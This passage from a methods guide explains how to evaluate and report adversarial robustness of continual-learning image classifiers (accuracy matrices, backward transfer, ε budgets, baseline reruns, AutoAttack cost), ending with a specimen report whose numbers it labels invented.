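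The central result to report is the accuracy matrix, once for clean images and once for each attack run at every stage. Averages can hide large differences between learners, since an average robust accuracy of 5.8% over ten tasks could mean 5.8% on every task, or 58% on the newest and 0% on the rest. The second case is probably close to what happened with TRADES in the experiments of Cho and colleagues, who found that most baselines completely forgot the first task once they had learned another.

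Robust backward transfer needs particular care, because a learner that was never very robust has little to lose. These are three of the methods that Cho and colleagues ran on Split CIFAR-100 without a replay buffer. The second column comes from the next two, by the calculation used for GEM earlier:

| Method | PGD accuracy just after learning (%) | Robust backward transfer (points) | Final PGD accuracy (%) | Final AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
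|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.3 | −48.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| R-LwF-MC | 25.9 | −19.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| R-EWC-on | 20.5 | −19.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Authors should report robust accuracy just after learning alongside backward transfer and final accuracy, because the number of points of robust accuracy lost doesn't show how robust a method is. R-EWC-on lost less than half as many points as TRADES but ended with half its robust accuracy. R-LwF-MC lost the same number of points as R-EWC-on but ended with more than twice its robust accuracy. Authors should also name the attack behind each figure and use the same one at both stages. Subtracting PGD accuracy just after learning from AutoAttack accuracy at the end would count the difference between the attacks as forgetting.

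Authors should report PGD and AutoAttack results for the final model side by side, at the same budget. FGSM is still useful as a sanity check. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. Authors should also report the result for each seed and task order, so that readers can compare methods on each order and calculate their own intervals.

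### Choosing the perturbation budget

The perturbation budget should be small enough that the original label is still correct for the altered image. Authors should choose it before they see any results and use it for every method. An ℓ∞ budget need not change with image size, because it limits the change to each pixel value separately. RobustBench therefore uses 4/255 for all ImageNet models, whatever their input resolution.

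Ru and colleagues describe their perturbation budgets as slightly smaller than usual, but they ran AutoAttack with only a quarter of the usual budget on CIFAR-100. On the MNIST benchmarks they ran it at 20/255, about a quarter of the 0.3 (76.5/255) that Mądry and colleagues used to test their MNIST model.

Lowering the perturbation budget makes sense when, as they found, every method fails at the usual one. If all the learners end with accuracy near zero or near chance, their ranking is mostly noise. A smaller budget separates their scores, and a learner must resist small changes before it can resist larger ones.

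But Ru and colleagues also write that their method's advantage became evident after they reduced the budget. Their choice of ε therefore depended partly on the outcome, and a rival might have led at another value. Failure at the usual budget is also a result, because it shows how far the method is from meeting the standard for ordinary classifiers.

Methods can sometimes still be compared at the usual budget of 8/255. At that budget, the methods that Cho and colleagues ran on Split CIFAR-100 without a buffer ranged from 2.7% to 10.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, they trained on PGD examples, while Ru and colleagues mainly used a gradient penalty, which may give less protection at large budgets.

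The best solution is to report both budgets, along with a curve of accuracy against ε for the final model. ε values of 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would cover most image benchmarks. If two methods' curves cross, neither method is more robust at every budget, and the authors should say where the order changes.

The curve also helps check whether the attack is working, because accuracy should never rise with ε and should eventually fall to chance or below. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can do better than chance. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image.

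### When to rerun a baseline

Authors can safely copy a published result only if its attack, model and data match their own in all the details above. Otherwise they should rerun the baseline, as the copied figures in *SHIELD* show. They should also rerun it if the original paper omits a setting or reports an impossible figure, such as a robust accuracy above the clean accuracy.

A copied result can also be out of date. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should cite 80%, because the original figure is wrong. RobustBench likewise lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result.

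Rerunning is much easier when the original authors have released their trained models, because a new attack then needs no new training. Without code, rerunning can take a long time. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

The rerun should be fair to the baseline. Cho and colleagues used the same network for every method and searched the same five hyperparameter values for their own method and the baselines. TABA had no public code, so they rebuilt it and warned that their results might differ from the original. Before comparing methods, authors could also reproduce the baseline's published result with its original settings to catch mistakes in the rebuilt code. They should also choose hyperparameters on held-out training images, because choosing them on the test images inflates the results.

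If a rerun is impossible, the published result can still appear in a separate part of the table, unranked and listed with its own settings.

### Saving computing time

The accuracy matrix for T tasks has T(T + 1)/2 entries, which gives the 55 mentioned earlier for ten tasks. Backward transfer needs only 19 of them: the 10 in the bottom row and the 9 measured just after the model learned each of the first nine tasks.

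Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 6.6 hours on one graphics card for a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-100. At the same speed per image, a learner with 1,000 of the 10,000 test images in each of ten tasks would need:

| Where AutoAttack runs | Model–task evaluations | Hours per trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | 10 | 6.6 |
| Final model, and each task just after learning | 19 | 12.5 |
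| Every task at every stage | 55 | 36.3 |

Comparing two methods over five seeds multiplies these times by ten, so the full matrix would take about 15 days and the bottom row less than three.

A sensible compromise is to run AutoAttack on the final model with all test images, and PGD at every stage. PGD with 50 steps takes 100 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack averaged almost 6,700 passes per image on the adversarially trained model that Melis and colleagues timed. At those rates, running PGD on all 55 entries adds only about 8% to the computation needed to run AutoAttack on the final model.

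This plan assumes that PGD works equally well at every stage, but the example of GEM on Permuted MNIST shows that it may not. If the PGD and AutoAttack results for the final model differ by more than a few points, the 9 extra AutoAttack evaluations are worth the time.

For heads with at least four classes, a short run of AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD may be a better choice for the intermediate stages. Its loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and colleagues used three target classes with 20 steps each, and their results were within half a point of the full evaluation on average. A run of this length takes about as much computation as 50 steps of PGD.

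Authors can also run AutoAttack just once on each trained model and use the time saved to train with more seeds, which is a much better use of it. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was never more than 0.02 points.

### A specimen report

All the methods and numbers in this example are invented. It compares two continual learners, A and B, under these conditions:

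| Item | Both methods |
|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-100 in four tasks of 25 classes; all 10,000 test images |
| Task orders | Five random class splits and orders, each with its own training seed; A and B share them |
| Setting | Task-incremental, with a 25-class head for each task |
| Network | ResNet-18 without pretraining; all layers shared except the heads |
| Replay buffer | 500 images in total |
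| Defence | Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255, 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Hyperparameters | Ten settings per method, compared on held-out training images |
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1; rescaling inside the model |
| PGD | Cross-entropy on the task's own logits; 50 steps of ε/4; one random start; doubling the steps lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points |
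| AutoAttack | Standard version with default settings, on the task's own logits; code version given; no warnings |
| Baselines | Both methods trained and tested with the same code; no copied figures |

The first four rows for each method give clean accuracy and then PGD accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the five orders. The fifth gives AutoAttack accuracy for the final model:

| Method | Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
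|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After task 1 | 72 / 38 | | | |
| | After task 2 | 68 / 33 | 71 / 37 | | |
| | After task 3 | 65 / 29 | 68 / 33 | 73 / 39 | |
| | After task 4 | 62 / 26 | 65 / 29 | 70 / 34 | 71 / 37 |
| | Final, AutoAttack | 24 | 27 | 32 | 35 |
| B | After task 1 | 70 / 28 | | | |
| | After task 2 | 69 / 27 | 69 / 27 | | |
| | After task 3 | 68 / 26 | 68 / 26 | 71 / 29 | |
| | After task 4 | 67 / 26 | 67 / 25 | 70 / 28 | 70 / 29 |
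| | Final, AutoAttack | 23 | 22 | 25 | 26 |

The summary follows from the matrix, with 95% intervals over the five orders for AutoAttack:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Final clean accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Clean backward transfer (points) | −6.3 | −2.0 |
| PGD accuracy just after learning (%) | 37.8 | 28.3 |
| Final PGD accuracy (%) | 31.5 | 27.0 |
| Robust backward transfer under PGD (points) | −8.3 | −1.7 |
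| Final AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 29.5 ± 0.9 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |

Final AutoAttack accuracy for each order, in per cent:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.0 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| B | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Difference | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

PGD accuracy of the final models at other budgets, in per cent:

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
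|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.0 | 58.2 | 48.9 | 31.5 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| B | 68.5 | 58.9 | 47.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 8/255, A is more robust in all five orders, with an average lead of 5.5 ± 0.7 points under AutoAttack. B keeps a larger share of the robustness it gains, but it gains so much less that it ends up less robust. At 2/255, B leads by 0.7 points under PGD, so a comparison that reported only this budget and backward transfer would have favored B.
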